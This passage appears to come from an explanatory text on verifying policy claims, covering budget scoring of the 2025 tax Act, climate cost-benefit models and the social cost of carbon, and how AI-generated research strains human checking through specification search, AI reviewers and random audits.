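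People who want to avoid the dispute can look at the level of debt, which is the same whichever baseline they prefer. CBO projected that federal debt would reach 127% of GDP in 2034 with the Act, before any effects on the economy, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*.

A headline figure depends on more than the baseline. The next table adds estimates reported by the American Action Forum and in *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, a summary of CBO's 2026 re-estimate by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits. All six figures are CBO's estimates for the final law.

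| Effect on deficits | Baseline | Includes interest on the added debt? | Includes effects on the economy? | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves $0.4 trillion | Current policy | No | No | 2025–2034 |
| Adds $3.4 trillion | Current law | No | No | 2025–2034 |
| Adds $4.1 trillion | Current law | Yes | No | 2025–2034 |
| Adds $4.2 trillion | Current law | Yes | Yes | 2025–2034 |
| Adds $4.7 trillion | Current law | Yes | Yes | 2026–2035 |
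| Adds $5.0 trillion, if ten temporary provisions become permanent | Current law | Yes | No | 2025–2034 |

The period matters because the Act became law with only three months of the 2025 budget year left. Starting the period a year later drops a year in which the Act had little effect and adds one in which it is fully in force.

### Why estimates of growth differ

Several groups outside Congress run their own models, including the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the Yale Budget Lab, both at universities, and the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours generous deductions for investment. Their estimates are comparable only if they cover the same version of the bill. The House version, for example, made the full deduction for equipment temporary, while the final law made it permanent.

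The table draws on CRFB's summary, CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)*, and a comparison by Tax Foundation chief economist McBride in *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*. "Feedback" is the change in the ten-year deficit from effects on the economy.

| | House version: GDP | House version: feedback | Final law: GDP | Final law: feedback |
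|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | +0.5% on average | Adds $432 billion | +0.7% on average | Adds $125 billion |
| JCT (committee draft, taxes only) | +0.4% on average | Saves $103 billion | – | – |
| Penn Wharton | +0.4% in 2034 | Adds $411 billion | −0.3% in 2034 | Adds $420 billion |
| Yale Budget Lab | −0.1% in 2034 | Adds $861 billion | −0.2% | Adds $1.6 trillion |
| Tax Foundation (taxes only) | +0.8% in the long run | Saves $895 billion | +0.7% in the long run | Saves $1 trillion |
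| Council of Economic Advisers | – | – | +2.4% to 2.7% in 2034 | Saves $2.1 trillion |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the models treat government debt. In CBO's model, each percentage point added to the ratio of debt to GDP eventually raises the interest rate on ten-year government bonds by almost 0.02 points, and a one-point rise in that rate reduces private investment by 4.6%. Ten extra points of debt would therefore reduce investment by almost 1%. For the final law, CBO finds that growth lowers deficits by $280 billion and higher interest rates raise them by $405 billion, for a net cost of $125 billion. The Tax Foundation leaves out the effect of debt on interest rates and growth. Without the interest costs, CBO's figure would also be a saving, though a much smaller one than the Tax Foundation's. In Yale's model of the House version, the feedback came entirely from interest costs,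 and the rest of the deficit did not change.

The score also depends on what each model assumes people expect. JCT averages three models. In one, people expect the 2017 tax cuts to expire, so the extension surprises them, they work considerably more, and GDP rises by about 0.7%. In the other two, people already expect some extension and respond less, which brings the average down to 0.4%.

Penn Wharton projects that hours worked will rise by 0.6% by 2034, yet the feedback adds to deficits. The extra work comes mainly from low-paid people who lose benefits, while better-paid people use part of their tax cut to work less. Suppose low-paid workers earn $100 more and pay 10% of it in tax, while high-paid workers earn $80 less and would have paid 35% of it. Total earnings rise by $20, but tax revenue falls by $18. Some households in the model also cut their hours to get back onto Medicaid, the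 public health insurance for people with low incomes.

Penn Wharton's GDP estimate changed from a gain to a loss between the two versions, but part of the change may come from the model rather than the bill. The group says its newest model includes some chance that foreign investors will become less willing to lend. The model also assumes that the government will eventually introduce a value-added tax, because otherwise its debt would be unsustainable even without the Act.

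### The Council's estimate and its defence

The Council of Economic Advisers' GDP estimates are far higher than anyone else's, especially in the early years. In June 2025, its *The One Big Beautiful Bill* estimated that the Senate's text would raise GDP by 4.6% to 4.9% within four years, and in 2026 the Council gave the same range for the final law. CRFB's *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions* reports that other estimates for 2028 ranged from 0.1% to 1.3%.

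McBride identifies several faults in the 2025 analysis. About half of the short-run gain comes from extra consumer spending. The Council overstated the tax cuts behind that spending because it ignored some of the bill's tax increases. Including them would reduce the boost from consumer spending by about 10%. The Council also ignored the bill's spending cuts, which would reduce the boost by about 20% more. These corrections are reasonable, but they lower the four-year gain only from about 4.8% to about 4.1%, so they explain little of the gap.

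Most of the rest comes from what the Council thinks would have happened without the Act. It estimates that letting the 2017 tax cuts expire would have caused a recession, leaving GDP about 4% lower after four years and eliminating 6.1 million jobs. CBO's baseline also had the tax cuts expiring but included no such recession, which the Council considers an omission.

The Council has a case for its individual assumptions. It takes its response rates from published research, and its assumption that households spend 40 cents of each extra dollar is within the range of 32 to 51 cents that CBO's method produces for most of the Act's effects on households. The disagreement is about how much output new demand produces. At the Council's spending rate, the textbook formula gives about $1.67 of output for each dollar of new demand. In CBO's model, a dollar of new demand adds $1.15 of output over the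 first year, but the total falls to $0.50 after two years because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response.

The Council also reran its analysis with a more sophisticated model and got similar results, but that model covers only the business provisions, which account for 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP after four years. It doesn't test the household provisions, which account for 3.6% to 4.2%. Other sensitivity tests assume slower growth or higher interest rates on government debt. In each, the administration's combined policies still keep debt below the 117% of GDP that CBO had projected without the Act. When interest rates are high, that result depends on $3.5 trillion of further spending cuts and $3.5 trillion of tariff revenue. With growth of 2.5% a year, debt would be 113% of GDP without either. McBride objects that the Council counts the revenue from tariffs but none of the harm they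 do to the economy.

Finally, the Council cites what happened after the original tax cuts. In 2018 CBO expected them to reduce growth in real tax revenue through 2024 by about four percentage points. Actual revenue in 2024 matched CBO's earlier forecast, which had assumed no tax cuts. This shows that the 2018 forecast was too low, but not that the tax cuts paid for themselves. A pandemic, huge relief programmes and a surge in inflation also occurred in those years, and revenue might have been even higher without the tax cuts.

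### What outsiders can check now

A careful reader can find some errors immediately. The Council's conclusion gives a wage gain of $4,200 to $7,400 after four years, but its table shows that range for ten years and $3,900 to $7,100 for four. The error is minor and does not affect whether the model is sound. Readers can also look up which provisions expire and which baseline the law requires, though they may need a tax lawyer for the difficult parts.

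Outsiders can now run some of the official models too. CBO (2026) lists ten models whose code it released in February, including its models of tariffs and the Social Security trust funds. Its model of how taxes affect investment is also public.

JCT discloses less, according to the essay *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring*. The essay's main complaint is that JCT neither publishes the figures it uses for the *elasticity of taxable income* nor provides them on request. This elasticity measures how much reported income changes when people keep more or less of each extra dollar, and JCT uses a different figure for each income bracket.

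The choice of elasticity can change the revenue estimate a great deal. Suppose high earners have $100 billion of income taxed at 37%, and Congress raises the rate to 40%. They keep 60 cents of each extra dollar instead of 63, a fall of 4.8%. With an elasticity of 0.1, their reported income falls by about 0.5% and revenue rises by $2.8 billion. With an elasticity of 1, income falls by 4.8% and revenue rises by only $1.1 billion. Estimates in the studies JCT cites span this whole range, although the elasticities JCT uses should be lower than many of them because a conventional score leaves out changes in how much people work.

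JCT says it bases its elasticities on published research. It publishes important parameters for its three models of the whole economy, but not a rule for weighting the models, because it adjusts the weights to each bill. When Congress asked CBO similar questions, CBO replied that it tries to make its results replicable, but that the law protects some of its data, such as tax records. It can't release certain models because users could work backwards from published projections to the confidential inputs. That is a good reason to withhold those models, but it seems a much weaker reason to withhold a short table of elasticities, which would be unlikely to reveal anything about an individual taxpayer.

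### Waiting for the outcome

Some forecasts become easier to check with time. In February 2026, CBO (2026) projected growth of 2.2% that year and 1.8% a year afterwards, while the administration has claimed that its policies together will produce about 3%. By 2029 the two paths would be about three percentage points apart, a gap that should be easy to see in the data.

CBO regularly compares its past projections with outcomes and publishes code so others can repeat its evaluation of the budget projections. But a deficit forecast can turn out wrong even if CBO made no mistake, because Congress and the president keep changing policy. CBO's (2026) projection of total deficits for 2026–2035 was $1.4 trillion higher than its projection a year earlier. The Act added $4.7 trillion and tighter immigration policy added $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion.

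A forecast can also go unchecked because nobody collected the right data. CBO predicted that the extra tax enforcement funding enacted in 2022 would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of the 2024 budget year. A member of Congress put the actual figure at $1.3 billion and called this a serious error. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only certain initiatives, and that the tax authority had never tracked all the revenue from the new money. CBO had lowered its forecast because of slow hiring, so the original figure was probably too high, but nobody can say by how much. Checking the forecast would have been easy if Congress had required the tax authority to record this revenue from the start.

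No one can observe how the economy would have grown without the 2025 Act. That path is a missing potential outcome, like what a jobseeker who took a course would have earned without it. If growth reaches 3%, the Council can credit the tax cuts, but someone else can credit artificial intelligence, which CBO already expects to raise productivity. If growth stays near 1.8%, the Council can still argue that the Act prevented a recession.

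## Cost-benefit analysis and climate-economy models

A *cost-benefit analysis* tries to count gains and losses to everyone, including deaths and environmental damage, by converting them into money and adding them up. A budget score counts only the government's own money. US agencies do cost-benefit analyses for major regulations. When a rule affects the climate, the analysis has to cover centuries, so it needs a model of both the economy and the atmosphere.

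### Turning a regulation into one number

Suppose a rule would make factories spend $600 million now on filters that would prevent five deaths a year for 20 years. An analyst who values each death avoided at $9 million gets benefits of $45 million a year. The analyst then *discounts* later benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones. At a discount rate of 3%, $103 next year is worth $100 today, and the 20 years of benefits are worth $669 million, so the rule passes. At 7% they are worth $477 million, and the rule fails. White House guidance from 2003 gave both rates as defaults, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

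A checker can look up the price of a filter. The number of deaths is an estimate that depends on an identification assumption about how pollution affects health. The $9 million is partly an estimate and partly an ethical choice. Economists call it the *value of a statistical life* and usually infer it from wages. If jobs with an extra yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 pay $900 a year more than similar safe jobs, 10,000 workers together receive $9 million for accepting one expected death. The method works only if the jobs are otherwise alike and the workers know the risks. Wages also can't show whether a government should use the same figure for rich and poor people when richer people pay more to avoid danger.

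An analyst may also give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. Suppose the people living near the factories have half the income of those who pay for the filters, and the analyst counts their benefits double. At 7% the benefits rise from $477 million to $953 million, and the rule passes after all. Tax records can show what people earn, but choosing the weight requires a judgment about fairness. So does using no weights, which treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

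### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate matters far more over a century than over 20 years. Economists often derive it from a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The *rate of pure time preference*, δ, measures how much less people's wellbeing counts for each year of delay. The parameter η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

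In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for immediate and expensive cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate economics, favoured a more gradual approach. The table shows the values they used, and what happens when one of Stern's values replaces Nordhaus's.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of a $1,000 billion loss in 100 years |
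|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus in 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 billion |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Nordhaus with Stern's η | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | $32 billion |

The dispute is only partly about whether future people matter as much as living ones. Someone who gave them almost equal weight but kept Nordhaus's other values would still value the loss at only $18 billion. This is because at 2% growth, people in a century will be about seven times as rich, so with η = 2 an extra dollar will be worth about one-fiftieth as much to them as it is to people now.

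These values can decide whether a policy passes a cost-benefit test. *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2007) considers paying 1% of GDP now to avoid a loss of 5% of GDP in a century. The benefits are 4.5 times the cost with Stern's values, but only about a tenth of the cost with values that Weitzman thinks most economists would find reasonable (δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%).

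### Why observations don't settle the discount rate

Critics of Stern want the discount rate to match what investments earn. But safe government bonds earn much less than shares, so someone has to decide which return is relevant. Even if the relevant return were known, it wouldn't be enough to determine δ and η separately. Weitzman points out that with 2% growth, a rate of 6% fits δ = 2% and η = 2, δ = 1% and η = 2.5, or δ = 0 and η = 3. Growth over the next century also has to be forecast.

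Market returns also reflect how living people trade their own money between years, and people born in 2126 can't take part in those trades. *Ethics of the Discount Rate* (2007) accepts that comparisons with market returns are important but argues that these returns have limited ethical significance. Stern holds that being born later doesn't make someone's wellbeing count for less. The 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity dies out, which at that rate is about 10% over a century. Weitzman calls this approach paternalistic because it overrides the impatience people show when they save and invest.

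Nordhaus objects that near-zero discounting leads to absurd conclusions. In an example quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*, scientists discover that climate change will reduce world output by 0.01% a year from 2200 onwards. Stern's method would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption today to prevent this. Partha Dasgupta, another critic, calculated that Stern's values imply people should save 97.5% of their income in a simple economy where investments earn 4% and growth comes only from saving.

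Dasgupta objects to Stern's low η. Raising η to 2 cuts the saving rate to about 49% while still treating generations almost equally. With Stern's other values, an η of 2 gives a discount rate of 2.7%, which makes the $1,000 billion loss worth $70 billion today.

The best argument for using market returns is that climate policy competes with other ways of helping future people. A fund of $4.7 billion that earned 5.5% a year would grow to $1,000 billion in a century, so spending $100 billion now to prevent a $1,000 billion loss then would seem wasteful. This argument is convincing if someone will set up the fund and pay the proceeds to the people whom climate change harms. Nobody has done so, and a hypothetical return does not help those people.

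Uncertainty about the discount rate is a good reason to use lower rates for more distant years. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% for the whole century, the $1,000 billion loss is worth either $370 billion or $8 billion today. The average of these two values is $189 billion, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7% rather than 3%, the average of the two rates. This reasoning doesn't show which rates to average.

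### Taking a climate-economy model apart

An *integrated assessment model* combines a simple model of the economy with one of the climate. Its best-known output is the *social cost of carbon*, the damage in today's money from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus's model, DICE, dates from around 1990, and Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe a recent version. It works roughly as follows:

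1. The model projects population and output. Multiplying output by emissions per dollar, which start by falling 1.5% a year, gives industrial emissions.
2. It calculates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air and how much the planet warms. Doubling the concentration eventually raises temperatures by 3 °C.
3. It converts warming into lost output. The share lost rises with the square of the temperature increase, from 3.1% at 3 °C to 7.0% at 4.5 °C.
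4. It discounts the losses to the present.

A user can find the social cost of carbon by running DICE with and without an extra tonne of emissions and comparing the discounted value of consumption. Under current policies, DICE gives $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Part | How someone can check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Compare early projections with recorded output and emissions | Growth and technology over the next century or more |
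| Temperature | Run it on past emissions, and compare it with measurements and larger climate models | The response to extremely large emissions |
| Damages | Trace the figures to the original studies, and test those studies on held-out data | Warming beyond 4 °C, and effects that nobody has priced |
| Discounting | Recalculate the rate from its inputs | Which inputs to use |
| Social cost of carbon | Rerun the code | Whether the other parts are right |

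The temperature part of a climate-economy model can be checked against more evidence than the other parts. Barrage and Nordhaus report that the DICE model closely reproduces past carbon dioxide concentrations but poorly matches detailed models when simulating an enormous burst of emissions.

The damage figure, a 3.1% loss at 3 °C, is easy to break into three parts. A survey of published studies contributes 1.6 points, and a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, contributes 1 point. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last 0.5 points as a "judgmental adjustment" for effects the studies leave out. That adjustment accounts for about a sixth of the damages and therefore about a sixth of the social cost of carbon. A reader can confirm that the parts add up to 3.1%, but this model-relative check doesn't show whether 0.5 is the right allowance.

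DICE's discount rate starts at 4.5%, which Barrage and Nordhaus get by adding half of a 5-point risk premium to a 2% return on safe investments. They assume that cutting emissions, like most risky investments, pays off more when the economy does well, though they admit there is little evidence for the size of this effect. With a constant discount rate of 5%, the model puts the social cost of carbon at $32 a tonne, compared with $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%.

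### An equation that almost divided by zero

Rerunning a model's code can reveal errors that the published total hides. In 2010 the US government averaged the results of three models. *FUND*, developed by Richard Tol and David Anthoff, gave $6 a tonne, compared with $28 for DICE and $30 for PAGE. In *Climate damages in the FUND model*, Ackerman and Munitz (2012) added software switches to FUND so that they could turn its features on and off. They found that it predicted a net gain for agriculture, which cancelled out most of the other damage.

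They also found a mistake in how FUND related temperature to crop yields. To see how such a mistake can arise, suppose a modeller wants a curve that shows no effect without warming, turns at P degrees of warming, and shows a 2% loss at 3 °C. A simple curve with these properties is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{-2}{9-6P}\,(T^2 - 2PT),$$

where T is the warming and the effect is in per cent. The denominator is zero when P is 1.5. If P is 1.49, the curve shows a 74% gain at 1.5 °C of warming, and if P is 1.51, it shows a 76% loss.

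FUND drew its version of P at random to represent uncertainty, and some quite likely values brought the equation close to dividing by zero. A later version of the critique, *Climate Damages in the FUND Model* (2017), adds that the 95% range for the best farming temperature ran from 17 °C below current temperatures to 17 °C above them. The agricultural estimates also relied on research from 1996 or earlier.

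According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Costs of Inaction*, the modellers planned to fix the equation in the next version, but the government had used the faulty version. Ackerman recounts in *The Tol controversy* that Tol asked the journal to retract or correct the article and that the journal refused. After a second critique, Tol replied in *Debating climate economics* (2016) that the concerns weren't new and that the critics had repeated old mistakes, but he also described a few improvements to FUND that they had prompted.

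Finding the equation's flaw took little effort, but working out the right estimate required new research on crops. In 2017 Frances Moore and colleagues replaced FUND's agricultural figures with ones from more recent studies. The estimated effect on agriculture changed from a gain of $2.70 a tonne to a loss of $8.50, and the total social cost of carbon more than doubled.

### Whether the damage function means anything

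Robert Pindyck's *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) concludes that the models tell us "very little". Pindyck argues that modellers chose their damage functions more or less arbitrarily, with no theory and hardly any data behind them. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 4 °C of warming, so a curve that fits today's small temperature changes can take almost any shape at higher temperatures. In Pindyck's view, the models give an illusion of precision and leave out the main reason for worry, the possibility of a catastrophe.

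Defenders of these models reply that a decision about emissions requires some view of the damage, and a model at least makes that view explicit. Weitzman shares the worry about catastrophes but asks how anyone could assess Stern's advice without an overall model whose assumptions are clear. Barrage and Nordhaus add that a simple model can clarify the trade-off between consumption now and later without copying reality in detail.

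Newer models also use more evidence. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, estimated damages using separate studies of deaths, farming, energy use and rising seas. Of their estimated $185 in damages per tonne, $90 comes from deaths and $84 from farming. This partly answers Pindyck's complaint, since a checker can examine the study behind each figure. But the range for farming alone runs from a gain of $23 to a loss of $263. The figure for deaths also depends on an ethical choice, because the model values a life in proportion to a country's average income.

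Testing a damage function on held-out data may not help much either. *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) compared 800 plausible models of how temperature affects GDP. Many predicted held-out data about equally well, including some with no temperature effect. Among the best-performing models in which temperature affects GDP growth, the 95% range for 2100 ran from an 84% loss of GDP to a 359% gain. The models in which temperature affects only the level of GDP mostly gave losses of 1–3%. Past data can rule out some bad models but still leave a very wide range of forecasts. The retracted *Nature* study also shows that faulty data from one country can change an estimate substantially.

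Pindyck's criticism now seems too harsh for moderate warming but still largely right for extreme warming. Barrage and Nordhaus themselves warn against using their damage function much above 4 °C.

### How the official US figure moved

In 2008 a court ordered the US government to reconsider a fuel-economy rule because the government had put no value on cutting carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but said the value was "certainly not zero". The official figure has changed many times since then.

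| Year | Dollars per tonne | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Worldwide damage, 3% discount rate, average of three models |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | Damage inside the US only, discount rates of 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | Worldwide damage and a 3% rate again, with updated models |
| 2023 | $190 | Worldwide damage, a rate starting at 2%, new models of every part |
| 2025 | None | Agencies told not to put a money value on emissions |

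The figures use prices from different years and, in some cases, cover different years of emissions, so small differences between them mean little. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) explains that the figure fell in 2019 because EPA changed the discount rates and whose losses it counted. EPA kept the earlier models, so the fall did not reflect new science. Even at the old 3% rate, counting only American losses brought the figure down to $8. Supporters of worldwide figures argue that damage abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut emissions in return. Whether they will is partly a factual question, but how much a government should care about foreigners is a value judgement.

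The rise to $190 reflected new science, but the lower discount rate contributed more. Rennert and colleagues, whose model EPA used as one of its three sources for damages, traced a similar increase from DICE's older figure of $44. Updating the climate model and the economic projections raised it to $59, new damage estimates raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it to $185. They attribute 74% of the increase to the lower discount rate. That share depends on the order of the steps, because each change multiplies the effect of the others. If the lower rate had come first and raised the $44 by the same proportion, it would account for about 41% of the increase, which is still more than either of the other steps.

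EPA gave $120 and $340 as alternatives to its main estimate, using starting discount rates of 2.5% and 1.5%. It said all three figures were probably too low, because the models omit most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall. EPA published its code, so outsiders could repeat the calculation.

In May 2025 a White House memorandum ended the use of a common figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider emissions only as far as the law requires and not to convert them into money, because the uncertainties were "too great". EPA's proposal to repeal limits on power-plant emissions followed within weeks and put no value on the added climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. In February 2026 the administration went further and revoked the finding that had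 required EPA to regulate greenhouse gases at all, according to Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*

The memorandum is right that a figure with such a wide range can look misleadingly exact beside the price of a filter. But leaving climate damage out of a total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and the evidence doesn't particularly support zero. Rennert and colleagues' 90% range runs from $44 to $413.

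The social cost of carbon is still used outside the federal government. Pope (2026) reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that Virginia's new energy plan refers to it. Researchers are also still revising their estimates. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner calculate that allowing for warming that differs by season adds about 16% to the estimated damage to growth by mid-century (*Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, working paper, November 2026).

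### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Within a few years, researchers can observe a regulation's costs and some of its benefits and compare them with the agency's predictions. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson did this for 28 rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). Regulators had overestimated total costs for 14 rules and underestimated them for three.

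The rules may not have been better value than expected, however. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install filters at $1 million each, but only 700 comply. The total cost is 30% below the forecast, but the reduction in pollution probably is too. Harrington and colleagues found that such errors were common. For rules from EPA and the workplace-safety regulator, estimates of the cost per unit were often accurate, and when they weren't, they were too low about as often as too high. The main exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Regulators consistently overestimated the unit costs of these rules because companies found cheaper ways to comply than predicted.

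Later reviews compared the ratio of benefits to costs, counting a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later estimate.

| Review | Rules | Accurate | Forecast ratio too high | Forecast ratio too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House budget office, 2005 | 47 | 11 | 22 | 14 |
| Harrington, 2006 | 61 | 16 | 21 | 24 |

The first review suggests that agencies exaggerate the value of their rules, and the second suggests no clear bias. Both found that only about a quarter of the forecasts were accurate. The rules weren't a random sample, because the reviews could include only rules that someone had studied afterwards. The later figures are also estimates that depend on a comparison group or a baseline.

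These reviews can test forecasts of prices, compliance and pollution, but not the value of a statistical life or the discount rate, which a reviewer normally has to choose again. They also can't test most of the predicted climate benefits, because those occur many decades in the future.

### What sensitivity tables and agreement between models add

A sensitivity table shows how a result changes with its assumptions. In DICE, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the social cost of carbon by about 15, but roughly tripling the damages only about doubles it. A checker should therefore spend more time on the discount rate than on the damages, at least within those ranges.

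The table can also show when a disagreement doesn't matter. If a rule costs $500 million and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions, it breaks even at $50 a tonne. People who favour values of $120 and $340 a tonne can both support it without settling their dispute. But the rows aren't necessarily equally likely, and none covers an effect that the model leaves out. Weitzman complains that Stern's review presented its sensitivity tests as evidence of robustness when higher discount rates undid its conclusions.

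Reporting physical effects before pricing them can narrow the disagreement further. *The mortality cost of carbon* estimates that about 4,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 cause one extra death by 2100. People who disagree about discounting or the value of a life can all use this figure, though it depends on a model of how heat affects health. Cost-benefit analysis still requires monetary values, as the paper acknowledges.

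Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Barrage and Nordhaus were surprised by how closely recent models agree once they use the same discount rate. At about 2%, DICE gives $176, Rennert and colleagues' model gives $185, and EPA gives $190. This is some evidence that none contains a large coding error, but the estimates aren't independent, because EPA's figure is an average that includes Rennert and colleagues' damage estimates, and all three use versions of the same climate model.

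Models that share a method can also share its mistakes. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig measured damage from changes in global instead of national temperature, and in 2024 they estimated a social cost of carbon above $1,000 with a similar discount rate. The agreement of three models on about $180 doesn't show that this estimate is wrong. Checking it requires examining whether global temperature captures damage that local temperature misses, such as storms, or whether the estimate includes the effects of unrelated events that happened in the same years.

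## When claims are produced faster than they can be checked

Suppose a ministry receives 100 policy evaluations a year and its staff have time to check 50. If AI makes evaluations so easy to produce that 1,000 arrive, the staff can still check only 50, so the share they check falls from half to 5%. The ministry may still gain, because it can pick the 50 most useful evaluations from a larger pool. But it knows little about the other 950, and people may rely on them anyway.

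Laboratories can face the same problem. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade establishing how certain bacteria pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, an AI system from Google DeepMind proposed five explanations in two days and ranked the team's own first. Penadés could tell it was correct because his team had already done the research, but any other laboratory would have had to test the five explanations.

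### Evidence of a backlog

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that for 44% the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

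Scientists who saved time with AI saved almost seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Of these scientists, 46% spent more than a quarter as much time checking AI output as they saved. They came from online panels, which may include too many heavy users of AI. A longer list of untested ideas also isn't necessarily bad. Some AI output may get little checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after only about a third of their requests, though they may have checked other answers elsewhere.

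Conferences have clearer numbers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. It lists 1,665 for 2027, even though the organisers limited each author to five submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the increase to AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. It also reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

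In economics, however, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, found little evidence that AI had increased the number of papers, although a detection program classified at least one passage as AI-written in almost half of the economics papers on one large preprint site.

### A thousand AI-written policy evaluations

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich, uses AI to carry out studies from the idea to the finished paper. Between January and April 2026 it produced 1,000 papers on the effects of policies around the world. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott explain in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) that paying experts to review them all would have cost too much, so they used AI to look for errors.

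Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes *The Economist* as reporting that the AI verifier found errors in every paper and severe ones in 842, including some that invalidated the main result. *The Economist* also had a research-checking company review 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and one in ten had a grave error.

The two checks used different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The journals had also selected their papers from many submissions, while the APE figure covers everything the project produced, so a comparison with human first drafts would be fairer. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a test with the opposite result, in which AI reviewers ranked analyses by three AI systems above those by human researchers. That is weak evidence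 too, because AI reviewers may favour work that resembles their own output.

### Searching until a claim passes

A check becomes much weaker if the producer can keep trying until something passes. Suppose a training scheme has no effect, and a researcher tests it on 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level. The chance that no test is significant is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

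Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 schemes work, and that a test detects a working scheme 80% of the time. With one test each, 160 working schemes and 40 useless ones pass, so 80% of the schemes that pass work. If producers try up to 20 independent tests on each scheme and report only a successful one, nearly all 200 working schemes pass, along with about 513 useless ones, so only 28% of the schemes that pass work. Tests that share data usually give correlated results, so fewer useless schemes would pass in 20 attempts, but an AI agent can easily make thousands of attempts.

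A checker who knows about all 20 attempts can compensate by requiring a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5%, so that a useless scheme again has about a 5% chance of passing. But a finished paper often doesn't mention the failed attempts. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) warns that AI agents make such searches fast and cheap while giving researchers more hidden choices. Shin proposes evaluating the result on held-out data after the search ends.

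Producers can also commit to an analysis plan in advance. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* describes a system that turns a one-line topic into a full paper without human help. The system writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it has any results. This limits the search for favorable results within a paper, but a time stamp can't show how many other papers a producer started and discarded.

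AI reviewers have the same weakness as significance tests. Suppose a reviewer catches every arithmetic mistake but always misses unfair comparison groups. At first, passing the review suggests that the author is careful and probably chose a fair comparison group too. Once authors revise every paper until it passes, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer can't detect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. Princeton University's *SAgE* project has studied a similar limit on AI models that generate answers until an imperfect checker accepts one. A journal can reduce the problem by using a different reviewer for the final decision and not letting authors test their papers on it.

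### Random audits and penalties

A checker who can't examine every claim can audit some at random and punish the producers of false ones. If the checker audits a share q of claims, and an audit exposes a false claim with probability s, the chance of catching a false claim is qs. Suppose a producer gains G from a false claim that gets through and pays a penalty F if caught. On average, the false claim doesn't pay if

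$$F \ge G\,\frac{1-qs}{qs}.$$

The table shows the penalty needed when the gain is £10,000.

| Share audited | Chance that an audit exposes a false claim | Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% | £2,500 |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | £115,000 |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | £240,000 |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | £240,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | £1,240,000 |

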